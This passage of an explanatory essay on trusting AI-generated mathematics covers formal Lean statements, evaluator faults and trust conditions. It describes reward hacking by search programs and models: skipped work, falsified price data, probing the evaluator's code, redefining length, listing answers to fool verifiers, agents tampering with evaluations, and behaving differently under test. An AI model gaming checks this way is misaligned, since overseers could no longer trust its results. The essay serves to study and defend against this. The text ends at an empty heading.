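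The method works only if the error makes the statement easy to prove or disprove. In the audited set of 100, four statements were impossible to prove as written, but AlphaProof disproved none of them in 20 runs through the set. If an error turns a statement into a different problem that is also too hard for the prover, the prover's failure doesn't reveal the error.

Reviewers also use language models to compare the Lean version with the source. In one variant, a model translates the Lean statement back into ordinary language so that a mathematician who doesn't read Lean can judge it. This helps with missing hypotheses and swapped quantifiers, but less with errors that come from Lean's own conventions. For example, n − 1 < n naturally translates as "n minus one is less than n", which sounds true. A model may also write down what the author meant instead of what the statement means, and anyone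 who relies on the translation is again trusting a model.

The last remedy is to fix the statement in advance and prevent the prover from changing it. FrontierMath Erdős, a set of 68 conjectures for testing AI systems, does this with comparator, so a submission can't succeed by redefining a term in the statement to make the theorem trivial.

Bloom chose the 68 conjectures before the evaluation began, though AI systems had already attempted some of these problems elsewhere. If a problem contained several questions, Bloom picked the one closest to the problem's spirit, which was usually the hardest. Comparator can check a proof or a disproof but not a free-form answer, so Adamczewski and Bloom replaced the Hadwiger–Nelson problem with three conjectures. The problem asks for the smallest number of colors needed to paint the plane so that no two points at distance 1 have the same color. The answer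 is known to be 5, 6 or 7, unless the usual axioms of mathematics leave it undecided, and there is one conjecture for each number.

A formal statement is especially useful when someone else wrote it before the proof, since nobody can have shaped it to fit the proof. When OpenAI announced its result on the Navier–Stokes equations, it used the Lean statement already in Formal Conjectures, changing only notation and other technical details. Other researchers used the collection's existing statement of the Jacobian conjecture, a famous question about polynomials, to confirm a counterexample in 2026.

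Keeping a statement unchanged does not make it correct, however, and can preserve a mistake. Formal Conjectures never corrects the numbered releases it uses to compare AI systems, because scores from before and after a correction would not be comparable. Corrections appear in the next release.

Each method catches errors that others miss, so using several makes sense. All of them end with a person deciding whether two descriptions of a problem mean the same thing.

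### Short statements and long chains of definitions

A person can make that decision because a statement is usually far shorter than its proof. This is the heart of Erdős problem 125 in Lean, the one about digits in base 3 and base 4, with a little notation removed:

`0 < ({x | digits 3 x ⊆ {0, 1}} + {x | digits 4 x ⊆ {0, 1}}).lowerDensity`

The first pair of outer braces contains the numbers whose base-3 digits are all 0 or 1, and the second contains those whose base-4 digits are all 0 or 1. The plus sign forms the set of all sums of one number from each. The line means that this set of sums has a lower density greater than 0, and AlphaProof Nexus proved that false. A mathematician who has never used Lean can learn to read the line in a few minutes, and nobody has to read the proof.

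But the line is short only because other files define `digits` and `lowerDensity`, and its meaning depends on those definitions. A definition can be wrong even when its name looks right. Problem 274 is about whether certain pieces can cover a whole group, which is a collection of objects with an operation such as addition. The Lean version used an existing definition called `Partition`, which seemed to fit. For groups, however, it requires only that the pieces generate the whole group, not that they cover it. For example, the multiples of 2 and the multiples of 3 together leave out 1, 5 and 7, but they generate every whole number, because 3 − 2 = 1 and we can build the rest from 1.

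Definitions in Lean's main library are fairly safe, because people have proved thousands of theorems with them and someone would probably have noticed a serious mistake. New definitions haven't been tested this way, and Formal Conjectures has had to add 251 files of definitions and basic facts that the main library lacked.

Statements in advanced mathematics depend on many more definitions. In the discussion of problem 124, Buzzard gave the example of the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture, another of the million-dollar problems. According to the conjecture, two quantities attached to an elliptic curve are equal. At the time, Lean's library had a definition of elliptic curves but not of either quantity. The conjecture would take one line to state, but a reviewer would also have to read all the definitions it depends on.

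The risk grows with the number of definitions a statement depends on. Suppose a statement rests on 50 new definitions, and each independently has a 2% chance of containing an error that changes the meaning. The chance that all 50 are right is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. Testing the definitions and proving theorems about them can improve these odds, but that takes a lot of work, and it has to be done before anyone can say what a proof of the final statement would mean.

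AI systems are also taking over more of this work, and most recent contributions to Formal Conjectures were written with AI tools. Tao warns that subtle errors in a formal statement can let a claim "be proven on a technicality", particularly if AI also wrote the statement. A model that writes both the definitions and the proof can make the theorem easier in many places, either by accident or because its training rewarded proofs that pass. The kernel would accept the result, so a reviewer would have to find the weak definition by reading.

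## When the search exploits faults in the evaluator

A badly written formal statement lets a prover succeed without answering the intended question, and a badly written evaluator does the same for a search program. **Reward hacking** means raising a score without achieving what the score's author wanted it to measure. It doesn't require intent to deceive, because a search keeps any program that scores well, whether it solves the problem or exploits a fault in the evaluator.

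### Why rare faults get found

Suppose one candidate in a million triggers a fault in an evaluator. A programmer who tests the evaluator on 1,000 random candidates has a 99.9% chance of missing the fault, but a search that tries a million has a 63% chance of hitting it. If the fault raises the score, the search will use the candidate that triggered it as a parent, and many of its descendants will exploit the fault too.

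*LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) examines 600 runs of systems similar to AlphaEvolve, including one task in which the search exploited a fault in the evaluator. Programs had to schedule 300 transactions for the highest throughput. The best program scored about five times the baseline, but it had scheduled only three transactions, which went undetected because the evaluator never counted how many were scheduled.

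Programs that skipped transactions won only 3 of the 120 runs on this task. In the worst of those runs, the 69 top-scoring programs all used the same exploit, and more than a third of all candidates got the exploit's score. Researchers usually report the best result from many runs, so a few such runs can determine the reported result. When Oved and colleagues excluded incomplete schedules, the winning method's fivefold advantage shrank to 2%.

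Reward hacking is older than language models. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of surprising behavior from across machine learning, many of them about systems that exploited the way they were scored. In one, a program playing a video game sought out drug-induced hallucinations in the game, which made it look successful. These accounts show that the problem occurs in many fields, but not how often.

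### A function tested at eleven points

Suppose we want a function on the interval from 0 to 1 that is never negative and has the lowest possible average. The answer is obviously the function that is 0 everywhere. But suppose we leave the problem to a search, with an evaluator that tests for negative values only at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. Consider

f(x) = −sin²(10πx)

At every multiple of 0.1, the sine is 0, so the function passes. Everywhere else it is negative:

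| x | 0 | 0.025 | 0.05 | 0.075 | 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f(x) | 0 | −0.5 | −1 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Does the evaluator test it? | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |

The average of this function is −0.5, which is impossible for a function that is never negative. A random function would almost never be negative nearly everywhere and still pass all 11 tests. But a search can reach the formula gradually, because any small dip between two tested points improves the score a little, and a deeper dip improves it more. Multiplying the function by 1,000 lowers the average to −500, so the score can improve without limit.

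A finer grid does not solve the problem by itself. If the evaluator tests every multiple of 0.001, the function −sin²(1000πx) passes instead.

We can repair the test if we know how steep the function can be. Let h be the distance between neighboring grid points, and suppose the slope is never more than L, upward or downward. Every x is within h/2 of a grid point g, so the function can fall by at most Lh/2 between g and x:

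f(x) ≥ f(g) − Lh/2

If the evaluator requires f(x) to be at least Lh/2 at every grid point, where L is the maximum steepness of f and h is the grid spacing, then f(x) is at least 0 everywhere. The slope of −sin²(10πx) reaches 10π, or about 31.4, so with h = 0.1 the function would have to be at least 1.57 at each grid point. It is 0 there, so the evaluator rejects it.

The repaired test is sound, but it rejects some good functions. For example, x² + 0.02 is always positive, and its slope on this interval is at most 2. With h = 0.1, the test requires a value of at least 0.1 at every grid point, and the function fails because its value at 0 is only 0.02. With h = 0.01, the required value drops to 0.01, and the function passes. So a finer grid does help once the test includes the margin.

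The evaluator also needs a value of L that is certain to be large enough, which it can calculate from the formula. The function −sin²(10πx) equals −1/2 + (1/2)cos(20πx), so its slope is at most 1/2 × 20π = 10π, and 10π is a safe value for L. Estimating L from the grid points would fail, because the function is 0 at all of them and would appear flat.

Georgiev and colleagues ran into the same fault in their 67-problem study. They describe a "cheating phenomenon", in which AlphaEvolve found loopholes instead of real solutions. In their examples, one evaluator tested for positivity only at separate points, and another relied on answers from cheap, unreliable language models. Georgiev and colleagues don't say how many of the 67 problems were affected.

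The 11-point test is an **unsound check**, because it accepts functions that lack the property it is supposed to establish. Such a fault can be just a missing line of code. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) describes a search for rules for choosing which parts of a text a language model should keep in a limited memory. One program scored well by keeping everything, because the evaluator didn't check that the selection fit in the memory.

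An evaluator can also have two different faults that a safety margin would not fix. It can soundly check the wrong property, or the candidate may be able to alter the check.

### Correct answers to the wrong question

A bijection between two sets pairs each member of one with exactly one member of the other. For example, {1, 2, 3} has eight subsets, and there are eight strings of three binary digits. We can pair them by writing a 1 in each position whose number is in the subset and a 0 elsewhere, so {1, 3} becomes 101. This rule explains why the two sets have the same size, and it works for longer strings too. Listing the subsets and strings in any order and pairing them off one by one also gives a bijection, but it doesn't explain why the sizes match.

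In *Even with AI, Bijection Discovery is Still Hard*, Brown, He and colleagues (2025) searched for bijections with OpenEvolve, an open-source system modeled on AlphaEvolve. Their evaluator measured how close each program came to a perfect pairing. Some programs listed both sets and matched their elements by position. The check was sound, since these pairings were bijections, but the researchers wanted rules that would teach mathematicians something.

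They told the model not to list the sets, but another loophole appeared in an unsolved problem, where the aim was to pair certain lattice paths so that two numerical properties, called area and bounce, trade places. One program calculated a path's area and searched through other paths for one with a matching bounce. It got a nearly perfect score, but Brown and colleagues say a mathematician would reject it immediately because it gives no insight into why the paths correspond.

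The same fault can affect model training. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave models descriptions of trains, some going east and some west, and asked for a general rule, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". The automatic check tested only whether the answer gave the right direction for the trains in the puzzle, so an answer that just listed the eastbound trains by name passed.

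Helff and colleagues caught these answers by renaming the trains and checking again. A rule about red cars still works after the change, while a list of the old names fails. GPT-5-mini gave no such lists at its lowest reasoning effort, 32 at medium effort and 84 at high effort. Some answers from GPT-5 models were lists disguised as rules.

The researchers then trained two copies of one model, one with the original check and the other with the renamed check. The first copy exploited its check more and more, while the second hardly ever did. This is good evidence that the check itself caused the behavior, though the experiment covered only one kind of puzzle.

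### Checks that the candidate can alter

In the CloudCast task, programs plan how to send data between several cloud providers as cheaply as possible. Oved and colleagues found that the simulator calculated each bill from price data the program submitted, instead of from the official network, so a program could lower its bill by reporting false prices. A rerun produced the same false bill, so the researchers had to compare the submitted network with the official one to expose it.

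Sakarvadia, Ciccone and Raffel (2026), in *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery*, found another exploit in CloudCast when they read the programs by hand. One program searched the running code for the evaluator's functions, which no real planner would have access to, and tried to use them to test plans before choosing one.

They dealt with this by discarding every score above 0.015, since the best legitimate programs they saw reached only about 0.01. The score is 1/(1 + cost), so 0.015 corresponds to a cost of about $66 and 0.01 to about $99. This crude cutoff would discard a real breakthrough that cost $60 and keep an exploit that scored 0.014.

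More capable systems may be able to interfere with much more than a price list. According to OpenAI, some of its AI agents interfered with their own evaluations in July 2026.

### Eleven mathematicians and 2,300 experiments

*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* gives the most detailed account of how researchers deal with reward hacking in practice. Google DeepMind gave 11 mathematicians from American and European universities access to AlphaEvolve for three months. Some rarely wrote code, while others were skilled programmers. After a 45-minute introduction, each worked on problems of their own choice and could ask the developers questions in a shared channel. They ran more than 2,300 experiments, or about 200 each.

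The study draws on interviews with the participants after three or four weeks and on an analysis of their messages and experiments. It reports that reward hacking was frequent but gives no rate, so it is better evidence about what went wrong than about how often it happened.

AlphaEvolve cannot edit the evaluator, but the programs it writes can still interfere with how they are scored. One participant reported that a program had created its own type of list and "updated the meaning of length". In Python, checking the length of a custom object runs code that came with the object. If the evaluator uses the result without verifying it, the candidate program is doing part of the scoring.

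The developers had collected common exploits and written them into the instructions for a critique agent, a language model that reviewed each experiment before it started. Participants could also try the evaluator on a few programs first. The critique agent caught many familiar faults, but new exploits still appeared during the searches. One participant said that often, when they "thought it was doing well, it was cheating". The authors acknowledge having only limited evidence for how well such tools work.

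The participants therefore kept rewriting their objectives. They typically ran a short experiment, looked at the best programs, changed the score or added a penalty, and started again. They began searches lasting days only after several rounds of this.

Sometimes the score had to be loosened to give the search direction. One participant wanted to cut through all the edges of a shape with as few flat slices as possible. The score counted only complete solutions, so it gave AlphaEvolve no indication of how close a failed attempt was. The participant asked about partial credit, perhaps for cutting most of the edges, but warned that "the 99% case is very different from the 100% case". A developer proposed a heavy penalty for missed edges, so that the search would still favor complete solutions. Partial credit makes progress easier, but a high score then no longer guarantees a complete solution.

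### Comparing the remedies

No remedy works against every fault:

| Remedy | Unsound check | Sound check of the wrong property | Check the candidate can alter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact arithmetic | Removes rounding errors | No help | No help |
| Isolating the scoring code | No help | No help | Removes most opportunities |
| Second reviewing model | Catches some exploits | Catches some exploits | Catches some exploits |
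| Separate final check | Works if it lacks the same fault | Works if it tests the right property | Works if the candidate cannot reach it |

Exact arithmetic matters because computers usually round decimals, and evaluators often accept tiny violations to allow for this. Suppose an evaluator for packing 26 circles ignores overlaps of up to 0.000001. A search can then enlarge every radius by half that amount and add 0.000013 to the sum of the radii. A gain this small matters because one of the packing records on EinsteinArena changed only the seventh decimal place.

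*Sharp Bounds for Truthful-in-Expectation Scheduling* (2026) shows how to avoid rounding altogether. Its program checks that a/b ≤ c/d, where b and d are positive, by checking that ad ≤ bc, which involves only integers. For example, 1/3 ≤ 0.333334 becomes 1,000,000 ≤ 1,000,002. The program places each square root between two fractions, and it recalculates the bounds in a certificate instead of accepting them as given.

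The search can still use rounded numbers. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) concerns how fast the work of multiplying matrices has to grow with their size. AlphaEvolve evolved a program that took about five hours per run and used rounded decimals. A separate program then converted the solution to fractions and replaced each logarithm with a fraction, rounded in the direction that could not make the result look better than it was. But exact arithmetic would not have fixed the 11-point test, because −sin²(10πx) is exactly 0 at every tested point.

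**Isolating the scoring code** means running the candidate in one environment and scoring its output in another. Only plain data, such as a list of numbers written as text, should pass between them. The scoring program then builds its own list and counts the items itself, so a redefined length has no effect. It should also take prices and other facts about the problem from its own files. Adamczewski used similar separation to check AI-written Lean proofs. Isolation would not lower the high score of the schedule with three transactions.

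A second model can review programs for exploits nobody has thought of. Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026), in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, tested such a reviewer on the problem of packing 26 circles into a unit square to maximize the sum of their radii. The reviewer read each new program and excluded any that seemed to exploit the evaluator. It flagged 16.6% of the programs from GPT-5.2-Codex in one setup and 7.8% in another, but none from the weaker GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini. This fits the idea that stronger models find more exploits, but there were only two runs of each setup.

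Without the reviewer, the stronger model reached scores above 10 billion, while the best genuine packings score about 2.636. The researchers discarded all scores above 3 from these runs, and the best remaining score was 2.63599, the same as the best with the reviewer. Unlike the CloudCast cutoff, this one can never reject a genuine solution, because the areas of the circles cannot add up to more than 1, which limits the sum of their radii to √(26/π), or about 2.88. It would still miss an exploit that scored 2.7.

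A reviewing model can make mistakes too. Brown and colleagues had a language model grade their bijection programs, and repeated grades for the same program ranged from the lowest to the highest. Useless programs survived when the grades had little weight, but when they had a lot, grades that were high by chance misled the search. They recommend using language models to filter out cheating rather than to assign scores, and having an expert regularly inspect the best programs.

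**A separate final check** allows the search score to be lenient while the test for accepting a result is strict. In AlphaEvolve's work on sphere arrangements, the total overlap guided the search, and the final check compared integer distances exactly. For a measured result, the final check can be a held-out test that was never used in the search or to choose between candidates.

*Harmony Harness* (2026) evolved the software around a coding model, aiming for code that worked and resisted attacks. One version got a perfect score on the 30 tasks used in the search, up from 46.7 for the original software, but the perfect score was an artifact. Another search method repeatedly produced versions that hard-coded the pattern of crashes in the search tasks. The paper therefore judges security on tasks not used in the search.

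A final check becomes less reliable if researchers keep revising the search until something passes. Suppose the check wrongly accepts 1% of exploits. If researchers submit 50 independent exploits, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will pass.

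## The conditions under which checking was enough

Nobody disputes the 512-point cap set, but some of the high scores in searches like AlphaEvolve's were meaningless. Two kinds of condition explain the difference. **Trust conditions** determine whether people can accept a result without trusting whoever proposed it, and **search conditions** determine whether a system is likely to find the result. Failing a trust condition is usually worse, because people may accept a false claim, whereas failing a search condition means the system may never find a good solution.

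### Six conditions for trusting a result

1. People can state exactly what they want to know.
2. A finite object or proof settles the claim.
3. The check is sound, and the proposer cannot alter it.
4. People can review the statement being checked.
5. The checked property is the one people want.
6. The object behaves the same way whether or not anyone is examining it.

These conditions justify trusting a result without assuming that the proposer is honest or competent. A sound check that the proposer can't alter accepts only true claims. If people have read the accepted claim and it is the one they care about, they have learned what they wanted to know about the object they examined. If the object behaves the same way in use as it did when examined, what they learned also applies to the object in use.

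### What happened where a condition was missing

Some problems are hard to state formally. In 2024 Lean's library lacked basic notions of olympiad geometry, such as incircles, and Hubert and colleagues found it impractical to write many geometry problems in Lean. They left the geometry problem in that year's olympiad to AlphaGeometry 2. Another problem in the contest asked how many attempts a snail needs to be sure of crossing a board with hidden monsters. The question is easy to understand, but a formal version has to define a strategy for a snail that learns from each failed attempt. Experts could not produce a formal version on the first day, and AlphaProof never solved the problem.

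Other claims are easy to state but cover infinitely many cases. Sometimes a careful choice of object gets around this. Georgiev and colleagues worked on a problem about functions f that are never negative and are zero outside the interval from −1/4 to 1/4. They wanted the largest constant C for which every such function satisfies

highest value of f∗f ≥ C × (area under f)²

where f∗f is the convolution of f with itself. Any single f gives an upper bound on C. If f is 1 on the whole interval, the area is 1/2 and the convolution peaks at 1/2, so C is at most (1/2)/(1/4) = 2. The best bound before AlphaEvolve was 1.50992.

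If f consists of flat steps of equal width, its convolution consists of straight line segments, and the peak must be at one of the corners. A program can establish the bound by calculating the value at each of the finitely many corners, whereas for a more complicated f it might have to search infinitely many points. The 11-point test in the earlier example failed because its functions could dip between the tested points, but a straight segment always stays between the values at its two ends.

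A lower bound on C has to hold for every f, so proving one takes a theorem rather than a single f. Google's scheduling function has only measurements to support it, without a certificate or a theorem.

Only the final check has to be sound. While AlphaProof searches, it uses two extra axioms as shortcuts. One lets it set a goal aside temporarily, and the other lets it switch from proving a statement to disproving it. Under the second axiom, any claim that leads to a contradiction is true, which would make every false statement provable. Hubert and colleagues therefore ran each finished proof or disproof through standard Lean and confirmed that it used only the three standard axioms, a check that any proof still relying on a shortcut would have failed.

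Reviewing the statement matters most when a model wrote it. Shortly before the 2024 olympiad, a panel of about three Lean experts judged a Gemini-based system's translations of 50 olympiad problems and found 60% of them correct. Without the review, a valid proof of a mistranslated problem could have passed for a solution to the original. Hubert and colleagues also had to correct miniF2F, a standard set of contest problems in Lean, because some of its statements were vacuously true.

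The last condition is that the object behaves the same when nobody is examining it. Volkswagen violated this condition when it sold diesel cars with software that recognized an official emissions test and reduced pollution while the test lasted. The test instruments measured the exhaust correctly, but on the road the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides.

A list of 512 points has no behavior that could change during a check, but a program does. One of the CloudCast programs searched the running code for the evaluator's functions and tried to use them to choose its plan. Outside the evaluation, it would have to plan without them. A language model can also behave differently when it is being tested, and recent models often recognize that they probably are.

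The table compares eight cases. Its first column of answers is about what people wanted to know, and the other answer columns are about what they checked.

| Case | Exact claim | Finite evidence | Sound, protected check | Statement people can review | Property people want | Same behavior unexamined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512-point cap set | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Kakeya formula, dimension 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
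| Kakeya bound, dimension 4 | Yes | Yes | No, people read the proof | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google's scheduling function | Yes | No | No, measured | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Function tested at 11 points | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| CloudCast program that looked for the evaluator | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Erdős problem 124 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only in the easier version | Yes |
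| Bijections matched by position | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

A result marked "No" can still be valuable, but anyone who accepts the scheduling function has to trust the people who measured it, and anyone who accepts the four-dimensional Kakeya proof has to trust the people who read it.

Every statement in the table is short enough for a person to review, so we can learn little from these cases about statements that are too long to review, or about objects that behave differently when examined. The only example of such an object is a program whose trick the researchers noticed by reading its code, and nobody can yet read the billions of numbers in a language model that way.

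### Three conditions for finding a result

Romera-Paredes and colleagues wrote that FunSearch works best on problems that have an efficient evaluator, a "rich" score that measures improvement rather than only success or failure, and a skeleton with an isolated part for the model to write. All three help the search, but a problem can have them and still have an evaluator that accepts false solutions.

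The skeleton matters less for AlphaEvolve, which can rewrite much larger parts of a program. In all three systems, the search conditions are that the check takes little enough compute to run many times, that little is lost when a candidate fails, and that the score is graded, so promising failures score higher than hopeless ones.

A system that proposes better candidates needs fewer checks, so each check can take longer. Checking a million cap-set programs at the full 30 seconds each would take 347 days on one processor. FunSearch typically ran 150 evaluators at once, which cuts that to just over two days. If each check took 100 hours of computing, as AlphaEvolve's can, a million would take more than 11,000 years of computing. But AlphaEvolve needs only thousands of checks. A thousand would take about 11 years of computing, which a large company can spread over many machines.

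The 2024 olympiad shows how useful it is when failures do little harm. Some problems asked for an answer as well as a proof, so the researchers had Gemini 1.5 Pro guess 500 answers to each, expecting nearly all of them to be wrong. AlphaProof then spent up to ten minutes trying to refute each guess. It eliminated 99% of the wrong answers to problem 1 and 98% of those to problem 2, but only 7% of those to problem 6, the hardest of the contest. A wrong guess wasted a few minutes of computing, but a bad scheduling function could do far more harm in a live data center, so it makes sense to try candidates in a simulator first.

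Georgiev and colleagues saw the value of a graded score when they looked for arrangements of cylinders that all touch one another. Scoring an arrangement by the distances between cylinders made the search faster and more successful than counting how many touched. With a count, two cylinders that nearly touch score no better than two that are far apart.

### How AlphaProof learned from pass or fail

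Romera-Paredes and colleagues thought that theorem proving was beyond FunSearch, because they saw no way to give unfinished proofs a rich enough score. They contrasted theorem proving with MAX-SAT, a standard logic problem in which the solver sets variables to true or false to satisfy as many requirements as possible. One requirement might be "A is true or B is false". Satisfying 98 requirements out of 100 is better than satisfying 97. But a proof with 98 good steps and two gaps may be nearly finished or hopeless, and Lean rejects it either way.

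AlphaProof got around this by learning its own measure of progress. Each tactic subtracts one point, so if a proof needs 12 more tactics, the score from that stage is −12. The network learns from finished proofs to predict this number for unfinished ones. If a tactic splits the goal into two parts that need three and eight more tactics, the score is −8, because only the longer part counts.

AlphaProof also needed problems of the right difficulty. It learned very little from another attempt at a problem it always solved or never solved. The program that assigned problems therefore favored new ones and those AlphaProof had solved in some recent attempts but not others. The pool of about 80 million statements contained plenty of suitable problems, and for the hardest problems, the generated variants provided more.

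The researchers discarded the failed attempts. Learning only from successes would have been very slow for an untrained model, which might never complete a proof, but AlphaProof's earlier training on human proofs let it solve some problems from the start.

The method took a lot of compute. The main training used about 80,000 chip-days, and translating the problems used about 100,000 more. The finished network could solve about 30% of non-geometry problems from past olympiads with only 300 search steps each, which early versions could not do even with vastly more search.

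A pass-or-fail check can be enough to learn from if it is sound and takes little compute, and if there is a huge supply of problems. Ordinary language models have since loosened the search conditions further because they need far fewer attempts, but the trust conditions have not loosened in the same way. If anything, soundness matters more with a stronger proposer, because it can find rarer faults in the check.

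### Did the researchers just choose easy problems to check?

These systems succeeded because researchers gave them problems with checkable answers, as the researchers themselves say. Romera-Paredes and colleagues deliberately focused on problems with an efficient evaluator. Georgiev and colleagues describe AlphaEvolve as a tool for constructing objects with good numerical properties, and most of their 67 problems could be restated as finding bounds on a number. Hubert and colleagues left geometry out of their set of 258 past olympiad problems.

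The objection doesn't affect any individual result. The cap set has 512 points no matter why anyone chose the problem. But it limits what we can infer from the success rates. A system that solves half of a set of checkable problems may be useless on half of the problems people care about.

The range of checkable problems has also grown. FunSearch could not handle theorem proving in 2023, but the next year AlphaProof earned olympiad points for its proofs. Mathematicians chose the Navier–Stokes problem and the polynomial Hirsch conjecture long before AI systems could attempt them. They chose these problems because they were important, not because they were easy to check, which answers part of the objection.

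It doesn't answer the rest, because mathematics is an unusual field. Mathematicians have spent centuries learning to state claims precisely and settle them by proof. The cases are good evidence that we don't need to trust the proposer when all six trust conditions hold. But we can't infer from them how often the conditions hold elsewhere, so we have to examine each kind of alignment question separately.

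### Whether a correct answer is what people wanted

Other critics accept that the answers are correct but object that correct answers were not the goal. In a September 11 declaration, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026), 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honors in mathematics, argue that AI companies harm the field by using famous problems as benchmarks. More than 7,200 people signed it within five days.

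The signatories describe famous problems as landmarks whose solution used to be a sure sign of new insight. Other mathematicians would study the solution, simplify it and connect it to what they knew, until ideally it reached a textbook for students. Solving problems was therefore a good **proxy** (a measurable stand-in) for understanding. AI systems can now produce solutions without that process. The signatories fear that mass-producing "true/false" statements could destroy the conditions in which new ideas develop. They also complain that companies rush to announce results without properly explaining the ideas or crediting earlier work.

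Stanislav Smirnov, one of the signatories, told China Newsweek that friends had compared mathematicians who complain about AI proofs to ditch diggers who complain about excavators. He replied that the dig is archaeological, and that an excavator would be faster but might destroy what the workers came to find.

In terms of the six conditions, the complaint is that the property being checked differs from the one people wanted. Lean establishes that a theorem is true, but the signatories wanted to understand why it is true. Brown and colleagues had the same problem on a much smaller scale with their bijections.

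Mathematicians don't all want the same thing, though. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, Gowers (2026), who also holds a Fields Medal, agrees with much of the declaration but describes a spectrum, from mathematicians who mainly want understanding and value problems as a way to reach it, to those who mainly want to solve problems and value understanding as a means to that. He doesn't want to tell the problem solvers that their temperament is wrong.

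Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, defends correctness more directly in a reply published by the website Proofs and Prompts in *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). Nguyen points out that mathematicians routinely rely on theorems they haven't fully digested. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups, for example, runs to thousands of pages, more than any one person can absorb. On this view, mathematicians can also build on a verified machine proof, and a truth can be useful before anyone understands it. The economist Tyler Cowen, in *The mathematicians rebel against AI* (2026), expects something similar in economics. Cowen finds it disturbing that fewer economists may carry the field's ideas in their heads, but still expects enormous benefits.

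Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher who wrote the other reply on Proofs and Prompts, agrees that mathematics is about understanding but also blames the field's own institutions. Universities have judged mathematicians by how many papers they publish since well before AI companies adopted this proxy.

Nguyen seems right about results that people already know how to use. Someone who needs the factors of RSA-260 loses nothing by not knowing how Lu found them. An engineer who needs fast attention code mostly needs it to be correct. Correctness alone is worth much less when people asked the question to learn something, as with Navier–Stokes.

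Henry Cohn argues in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* (2026) that even people who only want useful answers can't separate usefulness from understanding, because those who lack understanding tend to ask the wrong question. When people outside mathematics formulate a mathematical question, it is often not the one whose answer would help them most. Even a perfect check doesn't fix this, because it only confirms the answer to the question they asked.

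Trust therefore depends partly on understanding. It took people who knew the subject to see that the solved version of problem 124 was the easy one. People gain that knowledge mostly by working on problems themselves. Gowers recalls trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem at about 11. He failed, but he found a pattern in the differences between successive powers that made later lessons much easier to understand. If AI systems take over most of the problems, fewer people may get that practice, and it could become harder to find anyone who can tell whether a formal statement expresses the right question.

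## Alignment questions with exact answers

Some claims about a neural network are as exact as the claim that 512 points contain no line. A network consists of a fixed list of numbers and a fixed sequence of additions, multiplications and simple switches. A claim about its outputs on a stated set of inputs is therefore a mathematical statement that someone may be able to prove. So far, such proofs cover either very small networks or narrow claims about larger ones.

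### A range that holds for every input

Many networks use a switch called ReLU, which turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves other numbers alone. Here is a tiny network with two of them:

f(x) = ReLU(x + 0.5) − ReLU(x)

Suppose that x can be anything from −1 to 1 and that an output above 1 would be dangerous. We can't test infinitely many values of x, but **interval arithmetic** can cover them all by carrying the lowest and highest possible values through each step:

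| Quantity | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| x + 0.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| ReLU(x + 0.5) | 0 | 1.5 |
| ReLU(x) | 0 | 1 |
| f(x) | 0 − 1 = −1 | 1.5 − 0 = 1.5 |

This proves that f(x) is always between −1 and 1.5. The true range is 0 to 0.5, because f(x) is 0 until x reaches −0.5, rises to 0.5 at x = 0 and stays there. Interval arithmetic gives a wider range because it ignores that both ReLUs depend on the same x. For f(x) to equal −1, the first ReLU would have to be 0 and the second 1, but the first is 0 only when x is at most −0.5, and the second is 1 only when x is 1.

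The bound is sound but too loose to rule out an output above 1. We can tighten it by splitting the inputs. For x from −1 to 0, the second ReLU is always 0, and interval arithmetic gives exactly 0 to 0.5. If we cut the rest into ten pieces of width 0.1, interval arithmetic gives 0.4 to 0.6 on each. Together, the 11 results prove that the output stays between 0 and 0.6, which rules out an output above 1.

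Tracking formulas as well as numbers is often better. For x from 0 to 1, neither ReLU changes its input, so f(x) = (x + 0.5) − x = 0.5. Two pieces then give the exact range.

When a ReLU might be on or off within a piece, a verifier can bound its output between two straight lines. If z is between −1 and 1, for example, ReLU(z) is at most (z + 1)/2 and at least αz, for any α from 0 to 1. Every α in that range gives a valid bound, but some give tighter bounds than others, so the best tools search for good values of α.

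An untrusted system could propose the slopes and the splits, and a search could try to narrow the proved range, using its width as a graded score. In this example, the width fell from 2.5 to 0.6 and then to 0.5. The same arrangement worked for cap sets.

### Why "every input" is harder than "there is one"

A single input that produces an output above 1 refutes the claim that a network's output never exceeds 1, and anyone can check it by running the network once. A proof of the claim has to show that no such input exists. The cap set problem has the same asymmetry between finding a cap set of 512 points and proving that none has 513.

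Each ReLU is either on or off. Once we fix which are on, the network reduces to a linear formula that is easy to check. But 300 ReLUs have 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, on-off patterns. Good bounds can rule out huge numbers of patterns at once, but nobody knows a method that avoids this exponential growth in every case, and there is a strong reason to doubt that one exists.

The reason is that networks can encode logic puzzles like those in MAX-SAT. For any such puzzle, one can build a ReLU network that has a counterexample exactly when some assignment of true and false to the puzzle's variables meets every requirement. A proof that the network has no counterexample therefore also proves that the puzzle has no solution, and most computer scientists believe that some unsolvable puzzles of this kind have no short proof that they are unsolvable.

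### What verifiers can prove today

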